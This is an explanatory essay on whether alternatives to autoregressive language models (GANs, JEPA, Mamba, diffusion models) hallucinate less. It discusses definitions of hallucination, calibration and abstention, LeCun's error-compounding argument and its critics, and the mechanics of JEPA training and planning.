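# GANs, JEPA and other alternatives to autoregressive language models: whether they hallucinate less and learn differently

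## What is being compared, and what counts as hallucination

A language model is a neural network that has learned from a large body of text which pieces of text are likely to occur together. Nearly all the models behind chat assistants are autoregressive, meaning they write a reply one small piece at a time and choose each piece based on those before it. They also state falsehoods, often in the same assured tone as everything else, and researchers call these hallucinations. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe asking DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for Kalai's birthday and telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

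Researchers disagree about why language models hallucinate. Some blame generating text one piece at a time and have proposed other designs. The best known are the generative adversarial network (GAN) and the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). A GAN trains a generator to fool a second network that tries to tell generated data from real data. A JEPA trains a network to predict a numerical summary of missing data instead of the data itself. Other researchers expect any design to hallucinate, because they attribute the errors to the statistics of learning from text or to how developers reward their models. Testing either view requires knowing what changes from one design to another and which errors to count as hallucinations.

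### Writing one token at a time

The pieces are tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Kalai and colleagues give D/EEP/SEE/K as a possible split of "DEEPSEEK". When they asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds the name contains, it wrongly answered 2 or 3, partly because the network receives tokens rather than letters. A later DeepSeek model that spells the word out step by step gets it right. The network turns each token into an embedding, a list of often several thousand numbers, and its layers update that list using the surrounding text. Training tends to place embeddings with similar meanings close together. An embedding can also represent a whole sentence or a patch of an image.

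Let x be a text of T tokens. An autoregressive model gives it the probability

p(x) = ∏ₜ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

which is the product, over all positions, of the probability of each token given those before it. Take "the cat sleeps", and count each word as one token. Suppose the model gives "the" a probability of 0.5 as an opening, "cat" 0.1 after "the", and "sleeps" 0.2 after "the cat". The sentence then has a probability of 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.01. To write, the model draws a token from its probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. It does not go back to change a token.

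As Kalai and colleagues note, the chain rule of probability can express any distribution over whole texts as a product of next-token probabilities, so a good enough autoregressive model could match any distribution. Critics object to how these models work in practice. Wyatt, Joshi and Salim (2025), in *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation*, argue that token-by-token writing favours what looks best locally and lets small early mistakes build up.

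Training sets the probabilities by minimizing the cross-entropy loss. For each token in the training text, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. In the example, the three terms are −ln 0.5 = 0.69, −ln 0.1 = 2.30 and −ln 0.2 = 1.61, and their average is 1.54. If training raises the probability of "sleeps" from 0.2 to 0.4, the last term falls to 0.92. A true sentence and a false one add the same amount to the loss if the model gives them equal probability, so truth affects training only to the extent that people write true things more often than false ones.

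### What "architecture" runs together

People who ask whether another architecture would hallucinate less may be asking about the network, the training objective, the order of generation, or post-training. Developers can vary each more or less separately.

The network turns inputs into outputs. Most language models use a transformer, whose attention layers let every position draw on a weighted mix of other positions. The main alternative is the state-space model, which keeps a fixed-size summary of the text so far and updates it at each token. In its simplest form the update is hₜ = A·hₜ₋₁ + B·xₜ, where h is the summary, x is the incoming token's embedding, and A and B are learned matrices. In *Mamba*, Gu and Dao (2023) let B and other parts of this update depend on the token, so that the network can keep some information and drop the rest. Their three-billion-parameter model matched transformers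 twice its size. But they trained and tested it on ordinary autoregressive language modelling, with the same left-to-right prediction and the same loss, so their results can't be used to tell whether generating text from left to right causes hallucination.

Comparing transformers with other networks can show what the network alone contributes, which seems to be little overall. *Do Robot Snakes Dream like Electric Sheep?* (Huang, Parthasarathi and colleagues, 2024) compared transformers with recurrent models (the family that includes Mamba) and with hybrids on 20 hallucination tasks. Neither transformers nor the alternatives hallucinated consistently more often, but results on individual tasks did differ, sometimes by a lot. On questions about obscure facts, a Mamba-style version of the Falcon model scored 0.7 out of 100, against 17.5 for a similar transformer Falcon. When the task was to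 finish a famous proverb with an unfamiliar ending, the Mamba-style model scored higher, 58.8 against 38.9, apparently because it relied less on the memorised wording. The paired models also differed in their training, so the network may not explain all of these gaps.

GAN and JEPA belong under the second heading because both are training objectives, and both work with an ordinary transformer. *TransGAN* (2021) described the first GAN built only from transformers, and *Scalable GANs with Transformers* (Hyun, Lee and Heo, 2025) scaled up an image GAN whose two networks are both standard vision transformers. For text, *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trained off-the-shelf Qwen and Llama models against a discriminator, the GAN's second network, whose task was to distinguish their replies from GPT-5's. Those models still write from left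 to right. I-JEPA, the image system in *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2023), consists of three vision transformers. *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) presents its version as an objective for any network and tests it on more than 60. Wyatt and colleagues are wrong to list Mamba and I-JEPA as "non-transformer architectures" that sidestep next-token prediction, because Mamba predicts the next token and I-JEPA is a set of transformers.

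A model can also combine objectives. *DLLM-JEPA* (Nam, 2026) adds a JEPA loss to a language model's usual loss, as the earlier LLM-JEPA did. *The JEPA Paradox in Language* (2026) distinguishes such hybrids from a model trained only on the JEPA loss, and a hybrid's success is not evidence that a pure JEPA would work. The objectives also overlap. An ordinary language model computes an embedding h of the text so far, compares it with an output vector w for every token in its vocabulary, and turns the scores into probabilities. Its loss for the correct token y is −⟨h, w_y⟩ + log Σ exp⟨h, w⟩, summed over the vocabulary. The first term pulls h and w_y together, and the second stops every text from matching every token. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) points out that this has the form of a JEPA. The practical difference is that the language model's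 loss yields a probability for each token, and a pure JEPA's does not.

The order of generation can also vary independently. A diffusion language model such as LLaDA hides a random share of the tokens in a text and learns to fill them in, using attention in both directions. Nam gives its loss as cross-entropy averaged over the hidden positions. To generate text, the model starts with every token hidden and uncovers them over many passes. It is the cleanest available test of the criticism of sequential generation because it shares a network type and a kind of loss with the ordinary autoregressive model but drops the left-to-right order.

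| System | Network | Training objective | Order of writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary language model | Transformer | Cross-entropy on the next token | Left to right |
| Mamba | State-space model | Cross-entropy on the next token | Left to right |
| LLaDA | Transformer | Cross-entropy on hidden tokens | No fixed order |
| DLLM-JEPA | Transformer | The same, plus a JEPA loss | No fixed order |
| Qwen or Llama trained against a discriminator | Transformer | Cross-entropy first, then the discriminator's score | Left to right |
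| Transformer GAN (images) | Transformer | Fooling a discriminator | Whole image at once |
| I-JEPA (images) | Transformer | Predicting embeddings of hidden regions | Produces no images |

The last of the four is post-training, in which developers take a model pretrained on a large corpus and use human ratings or automatic rewards to refine it into an assistant that follows instructions. Rewards at this stage can teach a model to guess or to decline to answer, so they can change its hallucination rate substantially even when the network, loss and order stay the same. A commercial chatbot and a research prototype of a new design differ in all four respects, and most of the difference in their hallucination rates may come from post-training.

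### What counts as a hallucination

The meaning of "hallucination" has changed over time. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to 2019 work on machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers on summarisation then applied it to any passage that the source document did not support, even a true one. Once people began to question chatbots without supplying a document, the word came to mean a plausible false statement about the world.

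An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the prompt. The miscounted Ds are one example. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives another, in which the prompt gives 2001 as the year Google was founded and the model answers 1998. The answer is true, but it is still an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the prompt.

An extrinsic hallucination contradicts the world or the training data. (In older papers on summarisation, "extrinsic" meant only that the source could not confirm the statement, which might still be true.) A false statement can agree with the training data. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model whose training data end in September 2023. When a user asks in late 2024 about the latest Summer Olympics, it answers Tokyo. That is false but consistent with the training data, so *HalluLens* would class it as a failure of factuality, not a hallucination.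 If the same model describes the stock of a Hong Kong bookshop that does not exist, that is a hallucination whether the answer is checked against the world or the training data.

Their distinction is useful because no new training objective could give a model information about events after its training data end. It is also hard to apply, because outsiders can rarely inspect that data. Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia as a stand-in, assuming that most advanced models were trained on it. Most of the evidence on rival designs comes from tests that only check answers against real-world facts, so "hallucination" here means plausible output that is false or that the input or training data do not support. The Olympics case should be excluded where a test allows it.

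Liu and colleagues try to unify the definitions. They argue that each one assumes a reference world that determines what is true, a view that determines how much of that world the model has access to, and a policy for resolving conflicts between sources. Suppose a passage says that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and the model, asked where he lives, replies that he is fictional and has no address. That reply is a hallucination if the policy gives priority to the passage, but correct if it gives priority to the real world. Under their definition, an output counts as a hallucination when at least one of its claims is false in the reference world. One false claim in a ten-paragraph reply is enough, so a design that produces shorter replies will look more truthful unless the test accounts for the number of claims.

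Models have improved more on some kinds of error than on others. *HalluWorld* (2026), a test in which the researchers specify the reference world completely, found that the strongest models hardly ever misreport what is directly in view but still make mistakes when they must remember earlier observations or work out what an action will lead to.

### Calibration, abstention and self-knowledge

A model is calibrated when the probabilities it gives its answers match how often those answers are right. If it gives 100 answers a probability of 80% each and 80 are right, it is calibrated at that level. If only 60 are right, it is overconfident. A model can be calibrated without knowing much. Kalai and colleagues compare the model to a weather forecaster, and a forecaster who announces the long-run average chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which days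 are likely to be wet. They also reproduce OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, in which the pretrained model is well calibrated and post-training with reinforcement learning makes it less so.

Abstention means declining to answer, for instance by saying "I don't know". The survey *Know Your Limits* (2024) includes partial forms, such as a refusal followed by a hesitant guess. Abstention can substantially affect how often a model hallucinates. *KGHaluBench* (2026) tested models with questions about people, places and other entities. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both gave answers that matched the entity's description 38.8% of the time. Yet Llama hallucinated on 30.0% of the questions and Gemma on 58.7%, because Llama declined about 31% of them and Gemma under 3%.

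The way of counting also matters. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong guesses among the questions a model does not know. By that formula the same two models would score about 49% and 96%. In one ranking by Artificial Analysis, the firm that runs the AA-Omniscience test, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 67%. MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, tiny by current standards, had the lowest hallucination rate, 1%. Making so few wrong guesses is a merit, but the rate does not measure how many questions a model can answer, so it means little without the accuracy.

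Self-knowledge here means a model's ability to tell what it knows from what it doesn't. It doesn't imply consciousness, and researchers can test for it without looking inside the model. A model that declined half of all questions at random would halve its false answers without showing any self-knowledge. To show self-knowledge, it has to decline the questions it would otherwise get wrong.

### Four positions

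One view is that sequential generation is at fault. Wyatt and colleagues say that next-token prediction leads to greedy choices and accumulating errors, among other things, and they look for methods that plan or revise. Balestriero and LeCun are among the researchers who want networks to predict embeddings, so that a network learns the content of what is missing without having to reproduce its exact form. Others think that language models lack a trained critic. Chi and colleagues improved ordinary models by giving them one, but they measured the general quality of the replies, as judged by GPT-4o and human raters, and not their truth. Kalai and colleagues argue that the cause is statistical and would remain if the design changed, because a model that fits the distribution of text must make errors on facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, and most tests then reward it for guessing.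 Their argument assumes that a model fits the distribution of its training text, but not that it predicts the next word or is a transformer. A JEPA on its own does not try to fit that distribution.

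## The case against writing one token at a time

The best-known argument against sequential generation comes from Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then chief AI scientist at Meta. He presented it in March 2023 at *Do Language Models Need Sensory Grounding for Meaning and Understanding?*, a debate held at New York University by its Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness. Soon afterwards he explained it in a Twitter thread, reproduced on the Japanese wiki page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) credits the argument's formula to LeCun's 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, but in the thread LeCun refers readers to his slides from the debate.

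### How errors multiply

All the texts a model could write form a tree that branches at every token, and the correct answers to a question fill only a small part of it. LeCun lets e stand for the probability that a token takes the text out of that part. For an answer of n tokens to be correct, every token has to stay inside, so

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ.

If e is 1%, an answer of 100 tokens has about a 37% chance of being correct, and an answer of 1,000 tokens about 0.004%. The chance halves roughly every 70 tokens.

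LeCun accepts that e becomes smaller with better training and with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of post-training that uses people's ratings. But this only postpones the failure, since halving e just doubles the length of answer a model can manage. To get 1,000-token answers right nine times out of ten, a model could get only about one token in 9,500 wrong. In *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". His view had not softened by April 2026, when he told an audience at Brown that large language models are not the future of AI (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026).

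### Fixed computation and no search

LeCun also objects that an autoregressive model performs a fixed number of computational steps for each token. A transformer with 80 layers uses all 80 to produce the next token, whether it is completing "two plus two is" or predicting if a long program will crash. He adds that these models can't plan an answer, because they commit to each token before the rest of the answer exists.

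Because it doesn't plan ahead, a model that always picks the most likely next token can miss the most likely answer. Suppose the first token can be A, with probability 0.6, or B, with probability 0.4. The most likely continuation has probability 0.3 after A and 0.9 after B. The model starts with A and produces an answer with probability 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. The most likely answer starts with B and has probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36.

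LeCun's alternative is to search before acting. A world model predicts the result of a sequence of actions, a cost function scores that result, and the system searches for the sequence with the lowest cost. JEPA is his proposal for how to learn the world model. Some errors would still accumulate, because the system looks several steps ahead by applying the world model to its own predictions. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, points out that world models accumulate errors too.

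Both objections are strongest against a model that answers immediately. A model that writes out its working runs the whole network once for each token, so it can use more computation on a harder question. This can help even when the working has no content. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes a 2024 paper from New York University in which strings of dots worked in place of a readable chain of reasoning.

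An autoregressive model can also be used to search over whole answers. Brown (2026), in *RL for LLMs*, gives the example of Minerva, a language model for mathematics. Its score on a set of competition problems rose from 33.6% to 50.3% when researchers drew many solutions to each problem and took the most common answer. The gain levelled off before 100 samples. This kind of voting also doesn't help when the model's most common answer is wrong, for example if it usually gives the same wrong date for someone's birthday.

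### Constant, independent and permanent errors

As Miranda says, the algebra is fine, but he questions three assumptions about errors: that e is the same at every position, that errors are independent, and that a model can never recover from one.

The risk of error varies from token to token. A year of birth can easily be wrong, but the "of" after "because" is hardly ever a factual mistake. Suppose that only 20 tokens in a 1,000-token biography determine a name, a date or a place, and that each has a 1% chance of being wrong. All 20 will be right 82% of the time. The chance of getting everything right still decays exponentially, but with the number of risky tokens rather than the total number of tokens.

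The risk can also grow as the text gets longer, which is worse than LeCun assumes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested models that were given a complete plan and all the facts they needed, so they only had to carry out many simple steps, such as looking up a number and adding it to a running total. Accuracy per step still fell as the steps went on. Models made more mistakes when the earlier turns contained their own errors. Making the models larger did not fix this, but letting them reason before each answer largely did.

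LeCun has acknowledged the assumption of independence. Sawtell-Rickson recalls LeCun calling it a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, and PPC Land, a trade news site, quotes a slide from September 2025 that states it next to the formula. Errors that lead to further errors do not necessarily help his case, because at the same average error rate they leave more answers with no errors at all. Take answers of 100 tokens in which one token in 100 is wrong on average. If the errors are independent, about 37% of the answers contain none. If they come in runs of ten, a new run starts only about once in 1,000 tokens, and about 90% of the answers contain none, though the rest are much worse.

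Whether a model can recover from an error depends partly on what counts as correct. A model that writes "seven times eight is 54; no, it is 56" has made a false statement but reached the right answer. In LeCun's tree, it permanently left the correct part when it wrote "54", though someone who only wanted the product would say it recovered.

### Whether every step is right, or only the end

Miranda suggests replacing the formula with a model that has two states, on track and off track. At each step a text that is on track leaves it with probability e, and a text that is off track returns with probability r. If Pₙ is the probability of being on track after n steps, then

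Pₙ₊₁ = (1 − e)Pₙ + r(1 − Pₙ).

Over time Pₙ settles at the level P where departures and returns balance, so eP = r(1 − P) and P = r/(e + r). With e at 1% and r at 20%, P is about 95% and the average lapse lasts five steps. If r is zero, the equation for Pₙ reduces to LeCun's formula.

| Length in steps | Every step right (e = 1%) | On track at the end (e = 1%, r = 20%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 96% |
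| 100 | 37% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 95% |

Both columns describe the same process. A text of 1,000 steps almost certainly contains an error somewhere, but it is very probably on track when it finishes. The two-state model doesn't refute LeCun's arithmetic, because it gives the probability that a text ends on track rather than the probability that it contains no errors.

For a calculation, or a program that has to pass a set of tests, usually only the final result matters. If the model fixes its mistakes before it answers, they only waste time. In a biography or a summary of a patient's records, every statement matters, and a false date is still false even if the rest is accurate. Under the definition that Liu and colleagues propose, one false claim is enough to count as hallucination. Every step also matters when an agent acts in the world, because it may not be able to take back an email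 or restore a deleted file.

Real models probably fall between the two columns, because they correct some errors but not others. If e is 1% and one error in 100 is permanent, the chance of avoiding a permanent error over n tokens is (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ, which halves about every 6,900 tokens instead of every 70. Correcting most errors therefore slows the decline but doesn't stop it.

An outside check can greatly raise the recovery rate. Miranda's example is Lean, a program that accepts or rejects each step of a formal proof. Suppose a proof has ten steps and a model gets each one right 70% of the time. Without a checker, it completes the proof in about 3% of attempts. If Lean rejects every wrong step and the model may try each step up to five times, the model succeeds about 98% of the time, although it still writes one token after another. Miranda therefore thinks the useful comparison is between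 autoregressive models with and without a verifier. He proposes measuring success at different lengths to see whether LeCun's formula or the two-state model fits better, but his post reports no results.

No checker like Lean exists for most factual claims. A model that writes a wrong birthday gets no error message, and unless it can look the date up, any correction has to come from information it already has.

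### Snowballing

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, tested whether models use that knowledge. They asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 yes-or-no questions that take several steps to work out, such as whether a given number is prime. The models usually answered first and explained afterwards, and a wrong answer often came with a false explanation, such as a pair of factors that do not multiply to the number. When shown these false claims separately, ChatGPT recognised 67% of them as wrong and GPT-4 recognised 87%. So the models made most of these claims to match an answer they had already written, even though they had the knowledge to avoid them.

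This is good evidence that the order of writing can itself produce false statements, but it concerns models from early 2023. Even then, asking the models to reason first reduced the errors considerably, and current reasoning models reason first by default.

One explanation for why a model would stick to its own mistake comes from research on imitation in robotics. *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes a defence of LeCun by a commenter called Razied. In pretraining, a model learns to continue text that people wrote. When it generates, it has to continue its own text, which it treats as if a person had written it. In Razied's example, a model writes in a chess commentary that the queen has been captured when it hasn't. Chess books don't contain that kind of mistake, so the model has seen few examples of what should follow, and it carries on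 as if the queen were gone. Programs that learn to drive or steer by copying an expert have the same weakness, since experts rarely get into trouble and so rarely show how to get out of it.

Another comment under the post describes the drift mathematically. Let p be the distribution of human text and q the model's. A typical human text of n tokens has a probability of about exp(−n·H(p)) under p, where H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. For a typical text by the model, the probability under p is about exp(−n·[D(q‖p) + H(q)]), where D measures how far q departs from p. If the sum in brackets is larger than H(p), the model's text becomes exponentially less likely under p than typical human text as n grows. The reply in the thread was that almost any two processes diverge like this over a long enough text, and that what matters is whether each next step makes sense. That seems right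 to the extent that unlikely text need not be false, just as two novelists with slightly different habits would each be exponentially unlikely to have written the other's book.

Razied also says that the trouble does not come from "the autoregressive part". In his view, a model trained on enough of its own mistakes, each followed by a correction, could stay coherent for a long time. He thinks nobody will ever have such a dataset, because it would have to be many times larger than the internet.

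### Self-correction and long tasks

Reinforcement learning can give a model examples of recovering from mistakes without anyone having to write them. During training, DeepSeek's R1-Zero, one of Brown's examples, makes 16 attempts at each question, and the algorithm reinforces the more successful ones. The model learns from its own text, including attempts that go wrong and then recover. Brown's slides show its accuracy and response length rising together during training. Sequoia Capital, summarising an interview with researchers who worked on OpenAI's o1, including Brown, reports that o1 developed the ability to backtrack.

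If e had stayed the same, longer responses should have been less accurate. Under LeCun's formula, if responses grow tenfold, e must fall tenfold to keep accuracy constant. Training may well have lowered e, but backtracking suggests that recovering from errors also contributes. As early as 2023, a commenter on the LessWrong post considered it decisive that a model can write a wrong answer, reconsider and correct it, so the probability of error can fall as the text gets longer.

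However, this evidence concerns final answers, and a correct final answer does not prove that the model found and fixed its mistakes. Quanta Magazine reports that Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory trained models only on correct reasoning, yet they still sometimes wrote invalid steps before a correct solution. On one formal task, replacing the correct reasoning with wrong or irrelevant text did not make performance worse. In such cases, the written steps may not be the ones that produced the answer, and counting their errors does little to predict whether the answer will be right.

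Noam Brown, who built champion poker programs before he joined OpenAI, agrees with LeCun that a system should be able to think for longer about a harder problem. They differ on whether that requires a new design. Brown's 2026 slides do not mention LeCun or his formula, but they report that o1 worked for seconds, o3 for minutes, and the model that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad for hours. Systems built around current models now run for days or weeks. An agent that wrote 50 tokens a second for a day would produce about 4.3 million. For even odds of success under LeCun's formula, it could make an irreparable error on no more than one token in six million. (The Brown whom LeCun debated in public was Adam Brown, a physicist at Google DeepMind. According to The Decoder, they argued about whether predicting tokens can lead to an understanding of the physical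 world.)

Models still fail more often on longer tasks. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, rated tasks, mostly in software, by how long they take a skilled person. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model at the time, completed nearly all of the tasks that take people under four minutes and fewer than a tenth of those that take more than about four hours. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, found that this decline roughly fits a constant chance of failure for each minute a task takes a person. LeCun's curve has the same shape, so some errors do seem to be permanent in practice. But Kwa and colleagues also found that the length of task the best models complete half the time had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Developers achieved this with models that still write from left to right, which is hard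 to reconcile with the claim that only a redesign could help.

Some tests give a model no chance to recover from an error. Shojaee and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, had reasoning models solve puzzles of increasing size and found that accuracy collapsed beyond a certain point. *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, treats the result as further evidence that such models can't reason reliably about problems unlike those in their training. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, attribute the collapse partly to the way the experiment was set up. In one of the puzzles, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another. The shortest solution for k discs takes 2ᵏ − 1 moves, so each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves. A solver with a constant 0.1% chance of error per move would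 succeed 88% of the time with 7 discs, 36% with 10 and 2% with 12. A small, constant error rate can therefore cause a sudden collapse on this puzzle, as LeCun's formula predicts, so the collapse doesn't necessarily mean that the model has stopped reasoning.

Accumulated error can't explain why DeepSeek-V3 gave three wrong birthdays for Adam Kalai. Each answer was a date only a few tokens long, so errors had almost no room to build up. Whether an answer that short is correct depends almost entirely on e, and the formula doesn't explain why e would be high for one person's birthday and close to zero for another's. Kalai and colleagues try to explain that difference with a statistical argument.

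## The case for predicting representations: how JEPA works

LeCun wants AI systems to search through possible actions before acting. This requires a world model that can try many possibilities quickly and ignore details nobody could predict. He designed JEPA to learn such a model by predicting embeddings, also called representations. JEPA doesn't write text on its own, so it is only indirectly relevant to hallucination.

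### Predicting a hidden patch

Suppose a grey square covers one wheel of a car in a photograph. A generative model would learn by predicting the missing pixels, and its loss would include errors in details as small as the scratches on the hubcap. A JEPA only has to predict an embedding of the hidden patch. *The Annotated JEPA* (Litman, 2026) builds one from scratch and explains its parts. A context encoder turns the visible part of the picture into an embedding, and a target encoder produces an embedding of the hidden patch. A predictor then estimates the target embedding from the context embedding and the position of the patch.

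Dutta, Vyas and Roy (2026), in *From Alignment to Prediction*, write the loss for one image as

L = ‖g(f_θ(c)) − sg(f_ξ(t))‖².

Here c is the visible context, t is the hidden target, g is the predictor, and f_θ and f_ξ are the context and target encoders, with weights θ and ξ. The loss is the sum of the squared differences between the predicted and target embeddings. If the predictor outputs (0.8, 0.1) and the target embedding is (1.0, −0.1), the loss is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more.

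The symbol sg stands for stop-gradient. Training normally adjusts every weight that could lower the loss, but stop-gradient makes it treat the target as fixed, so only the context encoder and the predictor learn from the error. The target encoder follows the context encoder slowly instead. After each step its weights become

ξ ← mξ + (1 − m)θ,

which is a moving average. If m is 0.999, they move a thousandth of the way towards the context encoder's current weights.

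The predictor can succeed only if the context embedding contains information that determines the hidden part. To predict a hidden wheel, for example, it helps to know that the picture shows a car, but not to know the exact grain of the tarmac. Training therefore favours embeddings that capture objects and their arrangement.

I-JEPA applied this method to still images in 2023, without the hand-designed image distortions that many earlier methods relied on. After training, researchers usually freeze the encoder and train a small classifier, or probe, on its embeddings to find out what information the embeddings contain.

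### Collapse and its cures

The model can easily reach a perfect loss of zero if both encoders output the same embedding k for every picture and the predictor also outputs k, because ‖k − k‖² = 0. This failure is called representation collapse, and it makes the embeddings useless because they contain no information about the pictures. Balestriero and LeCun also describe a partial form, dimensional collapse, in which embeddings vary but use only some of the available dimensions.

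Even with stop-gradient and the moving average, the constant solution still has zero loss. These techniques make training unlikely to reach it, but nobody fully understands why. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) point out in *LeWorldModel* that the procedure does not in general minimise any well-defined objective. Balestriero and LeCun report that without the predictor or the slow-moving target encoder, such systems collapse and their accuracy falls to chance.

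A contrastive loss penalises the constant solution directly, by comparing matching pairs with mismatched ones. A common version is

−log [exp(s⁺/τ) / Σ exp(s/τ)],

where s⁺ is the similarity between embeddings of two views of the same picture, the sum covers that pair and the mismatched pairs, and τ sets how sharply the loss separates them. If all embeddings are identical, every similarity is equal and the loss is ln N for N candidates, or about 5.5 when N is 256. A language model's loss has a similar safeguard, the term that stops every text from matching every token. The disadvantage is that contrastive methods usually need large batches or a stored queue of mismatched examples.

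VICReg, a 2022 method that LeCun helped to develop, adds two penalties that need no mismatched pairs. The variance term penalises any coordinate that hardly changes from picture to picture. The covariance term penalises coordinates that rise and fall together, because otherwise the encoder could satisfy the variance term by copying one number into every position. But embeddings can satisfy both terms and still be oddly distributed. For example, points arranged in a symmetrical X can have the right spread in each coordinate and no correlation between coordinates. Maes and colleagues say that PLDM, a world model based on VICReg, needs seven loss terms and trains unstably.

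Balestriero and LeCun's LeJEPA (2025) constrains the whole shape. It pushes the embeddings towards an isotropic Gaussian, a bell curve that is the same in every direction. They prove that this shape minimises a probe's error when nobody knows in advance what the probe will have to predict. Testing for it directly is hard in hundreds of dimensions, so their regulariser, SIGReg, projects the embeddings onto random directions and checks whether each set of projections follows a one-dimensional bell curve. If every possible projection passes, the whole distribution must be Gaussian. The loss is

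(1 − λ) × prediction error + λ × SIGReg,

with λ as the only weight to tune. In a test with 512 dimensions, two of which formed an X, SIGReg found and corrected the X using 16 fresh random directions per step. LeJEPA needs neither stop-gradient nor a moving average. A probe on its frozen encoder reached 79% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test in which a model sorts photographs into 1,000 categories.

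SIGReg can still miss partial collapse. Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, made batches of 256 embeddings that used only 32 of 64 dimensions and adjusted them to lower the SIGReg score. The test accepted 90% of these batches as Gaussian. Sampling noise hides the collapse. If embeddings use 48 of 64 dimensions, their spread varies slightly across random directions, with a variance of about 0.010. A batch of 256 Gaussian embeddings shows a variance of about 0.008 by chance, so the two are hard to tell apart. Checking more directions doesn't help, but a batch of 1,024 cuts the chance variance to 0.002, and the test then rejects the collapsed embeddings.

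Das and Chaudhari also dispute that embeddings should follow a Gaussian distribution, because the proof that a Gaussian is best covers the worst case over all possible tasks, and real tasks have more structure. Their regulariser constrains the lengths and directions of embeddings separately. On ImageNet, it matched the accuracy of a LeJEPA variant with 4.7 times fewer passes over the data, and its final accuracy was 1.8 percentage points higher. Researchers can prevent complete collapse in several ways, but they have not settled how embeddings should be distributed.

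### Energy, and planning towards a goal

LeCun prefers to describe a JEPA in terms of energy, a number that scores how badly two things fit together. The energy of a context x and a target y is the prediction error,

E(x, y) = ‖g(f(x)) − f(y)‖².

A well-trained model assigns low energy to a car's bonnet paired with a wheel, and high energy to a bonnet paired with a patch of sea. A collapsed model assigns zero energy to every pair, so the energy doesn't distinguish a good fit from a bad one.

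Energies need not sum to one. To turn them into probabilities, a model would have to compute exp(−E) for every possible y and divide each result by the total. A language model can do something like this because its vocabulary is finite, often around 100,000 tokens. But there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible black-and-white images of just 100 by 100 pixels. In LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published conversation, LeCun calls a distribution over all possible video frames mathematically intractable. Comparing two energies doesn't require the total, but a JEPA therefore gives no probabilities to calibrate in the usual sense.

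Squared error is a problem when several outcomes are possible. If a coin may land heads or tails, the prediction with the lowest average error lies halfway between the two embeddings and may match neither. LeCun's general design therefore lets the predictor take an extra input, z, representing the unknown factors, which selects one of the outcomes. Litman notes that this matters more for predicting the future than for filling in part of a picture.

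To plan, a system also needs to know what its actions do. LeWorldModel, the system that Maes and colleagues built, predicts the next embedding from the current one and an action:

ẑₜ₊₁ = pred(ẑₜ, aₜ).

The user supplies a picture of the desired result, and the encoder turns it into a goal embedding z_g. The planner then searches for the action sequence that minimises ‖ẑ_H − z_g‖², the squared distance between the goal and the predicted embedding after H steps. Suppose z_g is (3, 1), and the model predicts that one sequence ends at (2, 1) and another at (0, 2). Their costs are 1 and 10, so the first is better.

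LeWorldModel searches for a plan with the cross-entropy method, which is different from the cross-entropy loss used to train language models. It samples many random sequences of actions, keeps the best-scoring ones, samples new ones near them and repeats. The system carries out only the first few actions, observes the result and plans again.

### Why proponents expect this to work better

LeCun's main argument is that much of the world can be predicted in outline but not in detail. The ideal gas law, for example, predicts the pressure of a gas without using the position of each molecule. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a field, where a model should predict the path of a moving object but not the position of each blade of grass. A model that has to generate every pixel uses much of its capacity on the grass. A JEPA's encoder can leave the grass out, since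 an embedding without it is easier to predict.

This argument is strong for video but weaker for text. LeCun himself says that in language the need to predict every detail is "not too much of a problem", because a model can assign a probability to each word. Litman makes the same distinction between pixels and tokens.

LeCun's second argument, the case for search, does apply to language. He accepts that a language model is searching when it writes many answers and selects the best, but he calls this very primitive. He would rather search among embeddings, which are continuous, so a system can calculate which small change to a plan would bring the result closer to the goal instead of sampling whole new answers to find a better one.

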